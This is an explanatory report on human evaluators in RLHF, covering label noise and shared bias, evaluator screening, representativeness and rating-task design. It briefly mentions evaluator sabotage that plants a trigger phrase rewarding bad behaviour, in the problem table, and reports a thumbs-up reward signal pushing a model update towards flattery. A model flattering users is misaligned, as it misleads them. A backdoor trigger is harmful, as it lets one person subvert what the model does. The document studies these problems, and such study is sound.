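# Bias and inconsistency among the human evaluators who train language models, and how to govern them

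## How human judgments train a language model, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people judge to be good. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent, but a fluent answer may not be helpful, and nobody has written a formula for helpfulness. Developers therefore pay people to judge the model's answers, and then use the judgments as training data. These people are evaluators, also called raters, annotators or labelers in the literature. A preference label is an evaluator's record that one answer is better than another or deserves a certain score.

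Evaluators make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with one another, and sometimes they share a bias that skews all their labels in the same direction. The harm an error does depends on what happens to the label after the evaluator submits it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Evaluators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. They were asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparing easier in some of the tasks. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

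In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used human judgments to train a language model to summarize text, in three steps that are still the standard description of the method. First, evaluators compared summaries of posts from the website Reddit; the public dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. Second, the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a post and a summary and outputs a single number, to predict which summary the evaluators would choose. Third, the language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. People preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human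 summaries.

In the third step, the algorithm maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the language model moves away from its starting behaviour. Without the penalty, tuning tends to end in nonsense that happens to score well.

Evaluators see only a small sample of the language model's answers. The reward model scores the rest, including answers unlike any the evaluators judged, and it reproduces their mistakes along with their good judgment.

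### What a wrong label does to the reward

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into a scale. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted split in evaluators' choices depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero means an even split, and a larger gap means a more lopsided one. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

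Suppose a user asks how to remove a tick. Answer A is two sentences long: grip the tick close to the skin with fine tweezers, and pull steadily. Answer B is five friendly paragraphs long and recommends smothering the tick in petroleum jelly, which is bad advice. If 90% of people who read both carefully prefer A, the formula gives a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

If each label also has a 10% chance of being flipped, because someone mixes up the two answers or clicks the wrong button, labels for A come from two groups. People who prefer A and record it correctly give 81% of all labels (0.9 × 0.9), and people who prefer B but record A by mistake give 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Together, 82% of labels favour A, so the learned gap is ln(0.82/0.18), about 1.5.

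More labels reduce the random variation in the observed share. With 100 labels, chance could easily move it seven or eight points away from 82%, and with 10,000 labels by less than one point. But the share still settles at 82% rather than 90%, so the measured gap between the answers stays too small. A still ranks ahead as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage. In the example, (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) recovers the original 0.90. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same kind of correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, and puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. Christiano and colleagues had earlier made a similar allowance by assuming a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, which amounts to 5% flipped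 labels because half of random answers are correct.

However, the correction needs one known error rate for all labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels at under 4% in one public dataset of human judgments, 39% in another and 48% in a third. Labels with an error rate near 50% would carry almost no information, so these estimates probably count honest disagreement as well as mistakes. The same paper argues that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts.

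An experiment on real reward models suggests that this clustering matters a good deal. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between none and half of the labels in a public set of human comparisons, then trained two reward models on the results. The average gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, compared with 19% in the tick example. Yet the usual quality measure, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a 10% swap rate, too little to draw attention. Wu then swapped 30% of the labels in chosen places. Swaps on the clearest pairs left the signal mostly intact, while swaps on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Both models were small by 2026 standards, and the larger one held up better, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to the biggest systems. But if real mistakes do gather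 on the close calls, a flat 10% rate understates the harm they do.

A shared bias can reverse the gap as well as shrink it. Suppose six evaluators in ten treat length as a sign of effort and always choose the longer answer, while the other four judge as before and make no slips. Answer A now gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the labels, and the learned gap is ln(0.36/0.64), about −0.6, so the reward model scores the petroleum jelly above the tweezers. Ten thousand more labels from the same kind of people would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. In this example, the order flips once about 44% of evaluators have the habit.

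Tuning can then magnify the mistake. The optimal solution to the penalised objective multiplies the model's original odds of giving A over B by exp(gap/β). The biased reward cuts those odds roughly in half when β = 1, and by a factor of about 300 with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that evaluators can err independently of one another and still err in the same direction, for instance because the same stressful working conditions affect each of them. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data yet, though the statistical point holds whatever causes the shared error.

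### Random error, bias, consistency and validity

An evaluator who clicks the wrong button makes a random error. Such errors have no common direction, so they add less noise to an average as ratings accumulate. An evaluator who favours longer responses has a bias, a tendency to err in one direction, and hiring more people with the same tendency does not remove it.

Self-consistency is how often one evaluator gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Someone who firmly prefers A but slips one time in ten will give matching labels on 82% of repeats (0.9² + 0.1²), so a score below 100% does not by itself show that the person's opinion wavers. Inter-rater agreement is how often different evaluators give the same judgment on the same item. Two people drawn from the population in the example, with slips 10% of the time, agree 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). *Open Problems and Fundamental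 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports similar agreement rates, from 63% to 77%, in three early projects. These rates do not show how much of the disagreement comes from slips and how much from real differences of opinion.

Validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure. If every evaluator always chose the longer answer, self-consistency and agreement would both reach 100%, but the labels would only record which answer was longer.

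An early failure of validity occurred in OpenAI's project behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the evaluators rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them rather poor. The researchers called it "perilous" to test a model on the same people whose labels trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has fitted their judgments. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This solved the problem as the researchers had defined it, because they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment. Reddit's readers might not have shared that judgment, which is a separate question of validity.

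### The work in 2026

Evaluators now do more than choose between two clips. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked internal documents, describes how OpenAI has hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation and sometimes a summary of the user's earlier requests. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. Under one instruction guide, answers should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors steering the chatbot away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

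The middle stage makes the evaluator's guess about the user's intent explicit, and the guess can be wrong. A careful, honest contractor who decides that the person with the tick mainly wants reassurance may well rate the friendly answer higher. The user could correct the guess but takes no part in the rating. Some ratings may also come from AI instead of a person. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI's projects have lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating.

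Human ratings are one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI judge assesses an answer against each criterion and the results are combined into one reward. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference labels are the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks that can't be checked automatically.

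People still decide what goes into the rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, writing the scoring guides used to teach and grade models, and compares the job to designing a bar exam. Some developers instead use software to derive rubrics from preference labels, so faults in the labels can pass into the rubrics. If a criterion rewards thoroughness without requiring accuracy, it biases every grade based on it from the start, unlike a mistake on a single comparison.

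People still have to make choices when training uses automatic checks. A program can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody has to decide whether brevity or style should also count, and how much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company weighs when it chooses reward signals. It also says that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably helped push one update towards flattery. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has bought preference data for model training, adds that people also write training prompts and devise tasks at the edge of what models can do. He writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown to outsiders.

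### An early catalogue of evaluator problems

The survey by Casper and colleagues, still the usual starting point on what can go wrong with evaluators, sorts problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method.

| Problem | How it damages the labels | Class in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and instructing evaluators | People picked for agreeing with researchers hand the researchers' views back | Tractable |
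| Harmful opinions | The model learns to pander to them | Tractable |
| Sabotage | One evaluator could reward bad behaviour whenever a trigger phrase appears | Tractable |
| Carelessness | Pay per item encourages haste | Tractable |
| Missing information | People watching flat images rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to reach an object | Tractable |
| Tasks too hard to judge | People with unlimited time missed over half the critical errors in summaries | Fundamental |
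| Misleading answers | Confident errors win approval | Fundamental |
| Unrepresentative conversations | Sampled conversations may not match real use | Tractable |
| Limited budgets | Careful ratings of long conversations cost too much | Fundamental |
| Limited forms of feedback | A choice between two answers omits how much better one is | Fundamental |

The problem in the last row does harm even when no evaluator is careless or prejudiced. In the survey's example, every evaluator sees that answer A is worth 1. Answer B is worth 10 to the 40% of evaluators who notice its merit, and 0 to the rest. B's average value is 4, four times that of A, but A still wins 60% of the comparisons.

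Casper and colleagues say the border between their two classes is soft, so some problems could move from one to the other. A problem they call tractable may also remain unsolved. A closely related problem, which they list under the reward model instead of the evaluators, is that a single score cannot represent a society whose members want different things. In the tick question example, the score gap is 2.2 whether the 10% who chose B sincerely preferred it or clicked the wrong button.

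### Who sets the rules, and who can check them

Developers and the companies that supply their contractors together decide who the evaluators are, what instructions they follow, whether a minority view counts as error, and how much weight each reward signal gets. Each decision can change the share of labels that an answer receives, and so change what the model tells its users. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users. Running an evaluator pipeline is therefore a question of governance as well as engineering.

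Users can inspect very little of the training process. Someone who gets the petroleum jelly advice cannot tell whether it came from hurried evaluators, a badly worded guide, a faulty rubric or something unrelated to human feedback. Project Lily's instruction guides became known through a leak, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor reading their conversations. Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

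Developers rely partly on a supplier for what they know about the evaluators. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth around $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with data delivered weekly and much of the early data wasted. Some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so even a developer that wanted outside scrutiny might have to negotiate for the right to allow it. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called for developers to disclose how they collect human feedback.

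## Choosing and screening the evaluators

A developer can get preference labels by paying crowd workers, trained contractors or subject experts, by surveying a sample of the public, or by collecting ratings from the product's users. This choice mainly affects how many labels are wrong when questions have a right answer, but on questions of taste or values it determines whose preferences the reward model learns to predict.

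### Where evaluators come from

Crowd workers take short tasks through online marketplaces, where a developer can recruit many of them quickly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings from 1,500 people in one month through the marketplace Prolific. Crowd workers suit jobs that need many independent judgments and little background knowledge. They usually get little training, and few ever talk to the researchers.

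Trained contractors stay on one project for weeks or months. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with it. Contractors can learn a detailed standard this way, but the habits of a few dozen people then affect all the data.

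Subject experts catch errors that a layperson would miss. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for AI companies, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. But credentials help only if the work draws on them. For the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Gretel Kahn interviewed four journalists who had taken such jobs. One spent six months at xAI tracing how the chatbot Grok had arrived at false claims about the news and correcting those claims. Another, who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, told Kahn, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all."

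Pollsters build a representative sample by matching its members to the population on traits such as age, gender and region. Only a sample like this supports a claim about what the public prefers. However, its members may know nothing about the subject, and they may still differ from the population on traits that were not matched.

Users know what they meant by their own questions, while outside evaluators have to guess. User ratings also cost very little. But users choose whether to leave a rating, nobody has tested them, and they may reward flattery, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up signal. They also ask different questions from other groups. Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to both their own data and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse among the recruited participants than among Arena visitors,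 and some small open models did better. The researchers had steered participants towards contested topics, while Arena visitors ask more about programming and practical tasks, so the gap may come from the questions as much as from the people.

### How a screening test works

InstructGPT's test is old by now, but it remains one of the few that a developer has described in detail. It had four parts:

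1. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. Candidates labelled the same set, and the researchers measured how often the two agreed.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to real customer prompts, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
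4. Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and used this question to help assemble a team with broad coverage.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively but without seeing candidates' names.

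A simpler test only removes people who can't or won't do the task. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, drew its evaluators from Prolific workers who were native English speakers from the US, the UK or Canada, had at least a bachelor's degree, and had an approval rating above 99% on earlier jobs. Fifty of them judged ten pairs of answers in which one answer was clearly better. Candidates had to get at least nine right, and the researchers hired 16.

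Someone who picks at random between two answers has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more of ten right (11 in 1,024). A candidate who judges 95% of such pairs correctly passes 91% of the time, and one who judges 80% correctly passes 38% of the time. So ten items are enough to exclude guessers, but they only roughly separate good candidates from mediocre ones. Easy items also reveal little about how someone handles close calls, where wrong labels did the most damage in Wu's experiment.

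Lyu and colleagues' evaluators often disagreed on ordinary items even after passing the test. They matched the most common choice of three other evaluators 67% of the time, compared with 48% for random picks. The rate was 74% on questions about numerical data and 63% on brainstorming, where people can reasonably want different things.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second, unscreened group from the same suppliers. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. This is surprising, because two parts of the test rewarded agreement with the researchers, and people who share a standard should also agree with each other. The test had other aims, such as finding people who notice harmful content, so the result does not mean that it failed. But the InstructGPT project offers no evidence that screening makes labels more consistent. The unscreened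 group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did.

In another check, the researchers trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the screened evaluators and had the models predict the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for evaluators whose labels had been in the training data. So for everyday prompts, it mattered little which of these evaluators provided the labels. But the evaluators all came through the same suppliers, and only about 1% of the training prompts asked for a moral judgment.

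### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI already judged evaluators by their agreement with its researchers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes briefing the supplier with about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves, and Stiennon and colleagues scored evaluators by how often they chose the summary that the researchers preferred. Agreement is a sensible test of skill on factual questions, but on questions of values it favors people who share the researchers' opinions.

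Suppose a test has 40 items, and candidates must give the same answer as the researchers on at least 30. Half the items are factual, and every candidate matches the researchers on 90% of those. The other half depend on values, such as whether a joke about religion is offensive. Candidates who share the researchers' outlook match them on 80% of the value items, and candidates with a different outlook match them on 50%. About 97% of the like-minded candidates pass, but only 29% of the others do. If equal numbers of each apply, 77% of the people hired share the researchers' outlook, even though both groups are equally good on the facts.

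The remedy in this example is to score the two halves separately and apply the cutoff only to the factual half. Someone must first decide which items are factual, and people may disagree about that too.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the evaluators and the researchers. Of the roughly 40 contractors, 19 answered a demographic survey. About half of the respondents were Southeast Asian, three quarters were under 35, nine in ten had a degree, and none was 65 or older. The model also trained on prompts from OpenAI's customers, whom the company picked from a waiting list for most of the project. The list began with OpenAI employees, which biased the customer group towards the company's own networks.

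### An experiment on rational evaluators

*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal et al., 2025) argues for choosing evaluators by reasoning ability. The researchers gave ten participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, a 20-item rationality test and grouped them by score. Each participant then judged whether GPT-4's answers to 25 multiple-choice rationality questions were correct, and also evaluated 25 questions that GPT-4 had written. Participants judged the same answers in two rounds, and the researchers measured self-consistency as the share of judgments that stayed the same.

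The second measure, which they call bias deviation, is

BD = (1/N) Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

where Fᵢ is 1 if the evaluator marks answer i as correct and 0 if not, and Gᵢ is the entry for that answer in an expert's key. Each term is 0 or 1, so the result is the share of judgments that differ from the key. Despite its name, this is an error rate, and it does not separate bias from random error.

High scorers kept 92% of their judgments in the second round, and low scorers kept 45%. Bias deviation was 0.08 for high scorers and 0.34 for low scorers. Alsagheer and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is "a foundational requirement" for evaluators.

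The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The sample was only ten people, and one psychology doctoral student wrote the whole answer key. The screening test and the task also measured nearly the same skill, so the experiment mainly shows that people who are good at rationality questions are good at marking them. All the questions had right answers, but evaluators often have to choose between two acceptable replies. The results section also attributes the better scores to "legal experts" and contrasts them with the general population, but the method section describes ten graduates and mentions no lawyers.

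The 45% figure is oddly low. Even someone flipping a coin on two-way judgments would repeat about 50% of them in a second round, and the low scorers did better than coin flips, matching the key 66% of the time. If a person matches the key that often in each round and judges afresh each time, at least 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, of the judgments should stay the same. To fall below that, people would have to reverse themselves more often than chance predicts, perhaps because they remembered a question and had second thoughts.

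The shortfall could also be noise. The paper does not give the group sizes, but if the low group had five people, the reported standard deviation of 0.17 would mean an uncertainty of about 0.08 in the group's average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how inconsistent less analytical evaluators are, and other research has found that personal traits barely predict inconsistency.

The researchers propose pre-screening evaluators, auditing their consistency and giving more weight to reliable ones. Pre-screening is reasonable for tasks with right answers if the test uses items from the actual job. A general rationality test is a poor substitute, because someone who does well on logic puzzles may miss a bad contract clause or a cold reply to a grieving user.

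They also propose recruiting evaluators through decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on rules written in software and keep their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The organization would recruit, rank and pay evaluators according to their track records, and software would automatically remove "consistently biased actors". The experiment did not test any of this. A ledger can show that nobody changed an evaluator's score later, but not that the score was fair. If software measures bias as distance from a key, it will expel people with minority views along with careless ones, as the 75% cutoff did in the example above, and nobody will review the decision. An outside auditor who kept a copy of the records would provide much of the same protection more simply.

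Alsagheer and colleagues also object that outsourcing to low-cost labour markets such as Kenya and the Philippines gives models a narrow range of perspectives. Yet their main proposal, a test that admits only people who reason like whoever wrote the answer key, could narrow that range further, and they did not check whether it does.

### Whose opinions models come to reflect

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Its similarity score falls from 1 to 0 as the answers get further apart on the scale of options. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, "a great deal", the score is 0.67 when the model always picks the second option and 0 when it always picks the last.

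The results below are for two OpenAI models, one with no feedback tuning (davinci) and one tuned on human feedback (text-davinci-003).

| Group | Untuned model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model was further from every group, but the gap grew most for conservatives and people on low incomes. Some of the increase has little to do with politics, because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real groups are divided even on contentious issues.

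The evaluators may not be the reason the models reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. People aged 65 and over were among the groups that all the models reflected poorly, and the survey of InstructGPT's evaluators found none of that age. But Santurkar and colleagues caution against linking the two, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. Also, only 17% of the InstructGPT evaluators who answered the survey were American, so it would be strange for them to have passed on the opinions of high-earning US liberals. And a feedback-tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, kept much the same profile as untuned models.

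*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested the link directly by training models on feedback from different groups. Feedback from women produced less toxic models than feedback from men (by 0.035). Models scored higher for emotional awareness when trained on feedback from liberals rather than conservatives (by 0.049), and from White rather than Black evaluators (by 0.046). Training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness, so the effects were limited to the quality that people had rated. Evaluators' identities can therefore change a model, though this does not explain the political tilt of any commercial system.

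*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models differ in how closely they match people's opinions overall, but that the ordering of social groups from best to worst matched is largely the same across models. If separate projects produce the same ordering, the cause is probably something they share, such as similar starting models or similar pools of evaluators. Replacing one supplier's workers with another's might not change the ordering.

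### Recruiting a wider public

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to find out what changes when more kinds of people take part. In the UK and the US, they recruited samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar share and a gender balance where possible. Without quotas, the countries with the most Prolific workers would have dominated. Participants came from 75 countries of birth. They each held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 models and rated the answers on a sliding scale, with no guidelines on what counts as good. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

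The researchers then simulated letting different groups choose a model. They drew groups of people at random, had each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everybody else. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 White people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited people who were not White less well. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the conversations where it appeared.

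Variety among the evaluators is not enough if the answers they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among answers that expressed different values. If a prompt mentioned a bereavement, for example, one answer might offer the comfort of faith and another might say that healing takes time. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

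This limits what evaluators can teach a model. When the researchers drew four answers from one model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. A religious evaluator shown four secular replies can only pick the one they dislike least. Adding a short instruction to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In training experiments that used an AI judge in place of people, models learned the intended values far better from the varied sets than from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models.

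Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. All the evaluators went through a training phase and attention tests, and the researchers audited their written explanations. None of these checks requires an evaluator to share the researchers' values, so a project can screen for competence and still recruit a broad range of people. However, the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain only 2,215 of the evaluators.

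Demographic balance also does not guarantee a balance of opinion. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which knowing annotators' demographic groups did not help a program predict their labels, but reaches a different conclusion from the same dataset. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' content moderation labels with those of different demographic groups and finds, in one test, that the closest groups varied by model. A developer who wants a range of views on religion or politics should therefore ask candidates for their views, where the law allows, instead of inferring them from age and ethnicity.

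### Matching evaluators to tasks

There is stronger evidence that relying on a narrow group of evaluators is dangerous than that any particular screening test is beneficial.

| Task | Evaluators | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in code, medicine or law | Subject experts | Hard items from the same field, with a key that several experts have checked |
| Applying a long or changing set of instructions | Trained contractors | A paid trial on real work |
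| Large numbers of simple comparisons | Crowd workers | Easy items that expose guessing |
| Tone, offence and contested values | A representative sample, with extra people from affected groups | Attention and comprehension only |
| Whether an answer met the user's need | Users | Little is possible, so someone else must check accuracy |

Many prompts belong in more than one row. In the tick example, a nurse can confirm that tweezers work and petroleum jelly does not, but has no special authority on whether a worried person would rather read two sentences or five friendly paragraphs. A developer could have nurses reject the unsafe answers first, and then ask users or a public sample to choose among the rest. If one group makes both judgments with a single click, the label may record the nurses' taste in prose or the public's beliefs about ticks, and it gives the reward model no information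 about which.

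## Writing the instructions and designing the rating task

Whoever designs the rating task decides what question evaluators read, which buttons they can press, how long they have and what practice they get first. Each of these choices can change the labels evaluators give to the same answers.

### The criteria

Some projects barely define the qualities they ask evaluators to judge. For an early public dataset, Anthropic largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmfulness", as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. The company hoped that a varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

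People read such words differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one evaluator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose the tick question gets two medically correct answers, one brisk and one reassuring. Six evaluators in ten take "helpful" to mean actionable and always choose the brisk answer, and the other four take it to mean supportive and always choose the reassuring one. Each evaluator is 100% self-consistent, but two picked at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

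Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the remedy for disagreement depends on its cause: personalised models might serve people with different values, but a question that people misunderstand needs rewriting. A developer who sees the 52% might blame carelessness or conclude that people want different things, when the question itself may be unclear. If all the evaluators misread it in the same way, even perfect agreement would hide the problem.

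Evaluators given longer lists of criteria still have to use a lot of judgment, because criteria conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) breaks one comparison into several acts of interpretation: the evaluator works out what the user wants, matches the request to broad principles, decides which principle takes priority, and then picks an answer.

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure this latitude in two public datasets about harmful answers. They had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles from an earlier project, taking each principle separately. In 15% to 20% of pairs, some principles favoured one answer and some favoured the other. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, the human evaluators still rejected that answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the second dataset. Buyl and colleagues call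 these choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, since the principles were not the evaluators' instructions and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. The figures are better evidence of how far people's own standards can differ from one plausible written standard.

Very detailed definitions can also backfire. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who worked hard to get high agreement when classifying television programmes by violence. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend precise rules for things people can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, but want evaluators to rely on ordinary understanding for concepts such as sexist language. On that view, a guide for the tick question should define medical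 accuracy precisely and leave warmth fairly open.

### Finding out how evaluators read the criteria

The most direct way to test how evaluators interpret a criterion is to interview them. A researcher asks them to explain the criterion in their own words, talk through a few choices, and say what would have changed their minds. If an evaluator says "this one would calm me down", the researcher learns something about their interpretation that repeat ratings would not reveal. But interviews are slow, and people may invent tidy reasons afterwards. A quicker alternative is to ask for a written reason with each label.

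Larger projects can also check for differential item functioning, which means that an item works differently for different groups of people. Suppose nurses and customer-service staff judge the same 20 pairs for helpfulness. The check takes three steps:

1. Set the tick pair aside and count how often each evaluator chose the answer that the guide favours on the other 19.
2. Match nurses with service staff who have similar counts.
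3. Compare the matched people's choices on the tick pair.

If 80% of the nurses but only 50% of the matched service staff choose the brisk answer, the pair is worth examining. Fifty people in each group would be enough to show a gap that large, but reliably detecting a gap between 80% and 70% takes nearly 300 in each. The check cannot show whether the groups read "helpful" differently or want different things from an answer, so interviews are needed to find out. It also fails if one group misreads the criterion on every pair, because the misreading also affects the counts used for matching.

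### Comparisons and scores

An evaluator needs a standard to score a single answer, but can compare two answers just by deciding which is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two formats lead to the same conclusions. Evaluators scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and in a separate task chose between pairs of the same answers or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into implied choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and found that the two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

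In most of the mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. This happened in about 45% of pairs, while the formats gave opposite winners in 14.2%. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. But two unrelated sets of labels with these shares of wins and ties would match about 33% of the time by chance, so the 40.6% agreement between formats is weak. Ordinary disagreement between people probably explains part of the mismatch. Within the comparison format, one person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

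The rating format also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers. When human judges compared these picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's 39.2%, against 33.9% for answers chosen at random. When judges gave scores instead, both methods improved on random choice by about the same amount, 4 to 5 points.

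*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company Nvidia, found much less conflict. Evaluators scored both answers on a five-point scale and then compared them in the same task. The difference in scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because people who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 may feel bound to prefer the first, and because the researchers had discarded outlying judgments. Even so, evaluators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so comparisons can evidently pick up differences that a five-point scale misses.

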